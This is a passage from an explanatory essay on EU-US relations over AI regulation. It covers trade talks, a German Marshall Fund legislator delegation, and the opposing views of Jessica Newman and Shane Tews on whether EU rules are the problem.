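Trade talks continued without the council. In a joint statement of August 2025, which dealt mainly with tariffs, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement did little to bring the two sides' AI rules closer together. Reinhardt, who by then worked for the leading maker of such chips, has no recorded comment on the statement or the council.

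Academics have tried to keep talking separately from the governments. In *AI Governance Democracy*, a group that met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in March 2025 called for continued dialogue despite what it described as recent setbacks between the governments. Crum gives a theoretical reason for such efforts, arguing that talk of a Brussels effect presents the EU's relations with other countries as more competitive than they need to be.

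### State lawmakers in Paris and Brussels

The US federal government opposes European regulation, and the states write most American AI laws, so state legislators are now an obvious group for Europeans to talk to. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund, an American organisation that promotes transatlantic cooperation, took three of them to Paris and Brussels: Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, and the Democrats Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. They met members of the French and European parliaments, Commission staff, researchers and civil society groups.

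The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* reports that the Americans had expected European officials to be devoted to heavy regulation, but found during the visit that many supported the Commission's plans to simplify its laws. The clearest common ground was children's safety, including privacy-protecting age checks and chatbots' effects on mental health, followed by "redlines", uses of AI that both sides might ban, such as social scoring. The organisation recommends regular meetings between legislators and a shared database of laws and audit results, so that a state considering an age-verification law could see what had failed elsewhere.

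This is good evidence that a visit can correct a misunderstanding, but weak evidence that visits change laws, because the delegation had only three members, all already leaders on technology policy, and the account comes from the organisers. The areas of agreement do not include hiring software or conformity assessments, which matter more to the small companies Reinhardt studied.

### Is the divide exaggerated, or is EU regulation the problem?

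Jessica Newman, who led an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, thought in 2021 that people exaggerated the transatlantic divide. She told Venkina, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the proposed AI Act was not extreme, since it banned a few uses, regulated high-risk ones and left most AI alone. American cities and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, were already doing some of the same work. Newman accepted that EU privacy law was stricter, but considered the differences over AI less fundamental.

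Part of this has held up well. According to Gundani-Charumbira's summary, Dunne said in 2026 that the NIST framework and the AI Act "now rhyme more than they clash". At the same conference, Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, presented a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which Germans and Americans had broadly similar attitudes to AI. The survey asked about military and police uses, so it offers little evidence about attitudes to AI in hiring or credit. Newman was too hopeful about Washington. She thought the planned AI Bill of Rights might lead to new laws or purchasing rules, but the Blueprint was not binding, and the next administration went in the opposite direction.

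Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, sees EU regulation itself as the obstacle. In *Rebuilding the Transatlantic Tech Alliance*, Tews (2025) argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws burden companies, discourage investment and leave Europeans waiting for products from Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Tews adds that the costs also hurt European start-ups, making Europe more dependent on the large foreign companies that can afford them. Tews still supports cooperation on cybersecurity, data protection, research and training, but wants Europe to put innovation before regulation.

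The delays are real, but regulation explains only part of Europe's weakness in AI. The German Marshall Fund also points to divided capital markets, energy costs and shortages of talent and computing power, and notes that many of the AI Act's provisions had not yet taken effect. Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies and found that they struggled less with the Act itself than with its overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery. This finding weakens the case against the AI Act but supports Tews's broader complaint about the accumulation of rules. It also suggests that the EU could address the problem by making its laws fit together, without deregulating.

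Reinhardt's remarks support parts of both positions. Her call for communication makes most sense if the two sides can still understand each other, as Newman believed. Her observation that some companies had withdrawn products from Europe because they feared breaking the rules matches Tews's account of delayed and missing services. But she drew a different lesson from such difficulties, at least in her fellowship years, when she worked on helping small companies apply the rules. In the sources found, she does not say whether American and European values on AI differ deeply, whether EU rules reduce innovation overall, or whether the United States should have a federal AI law.
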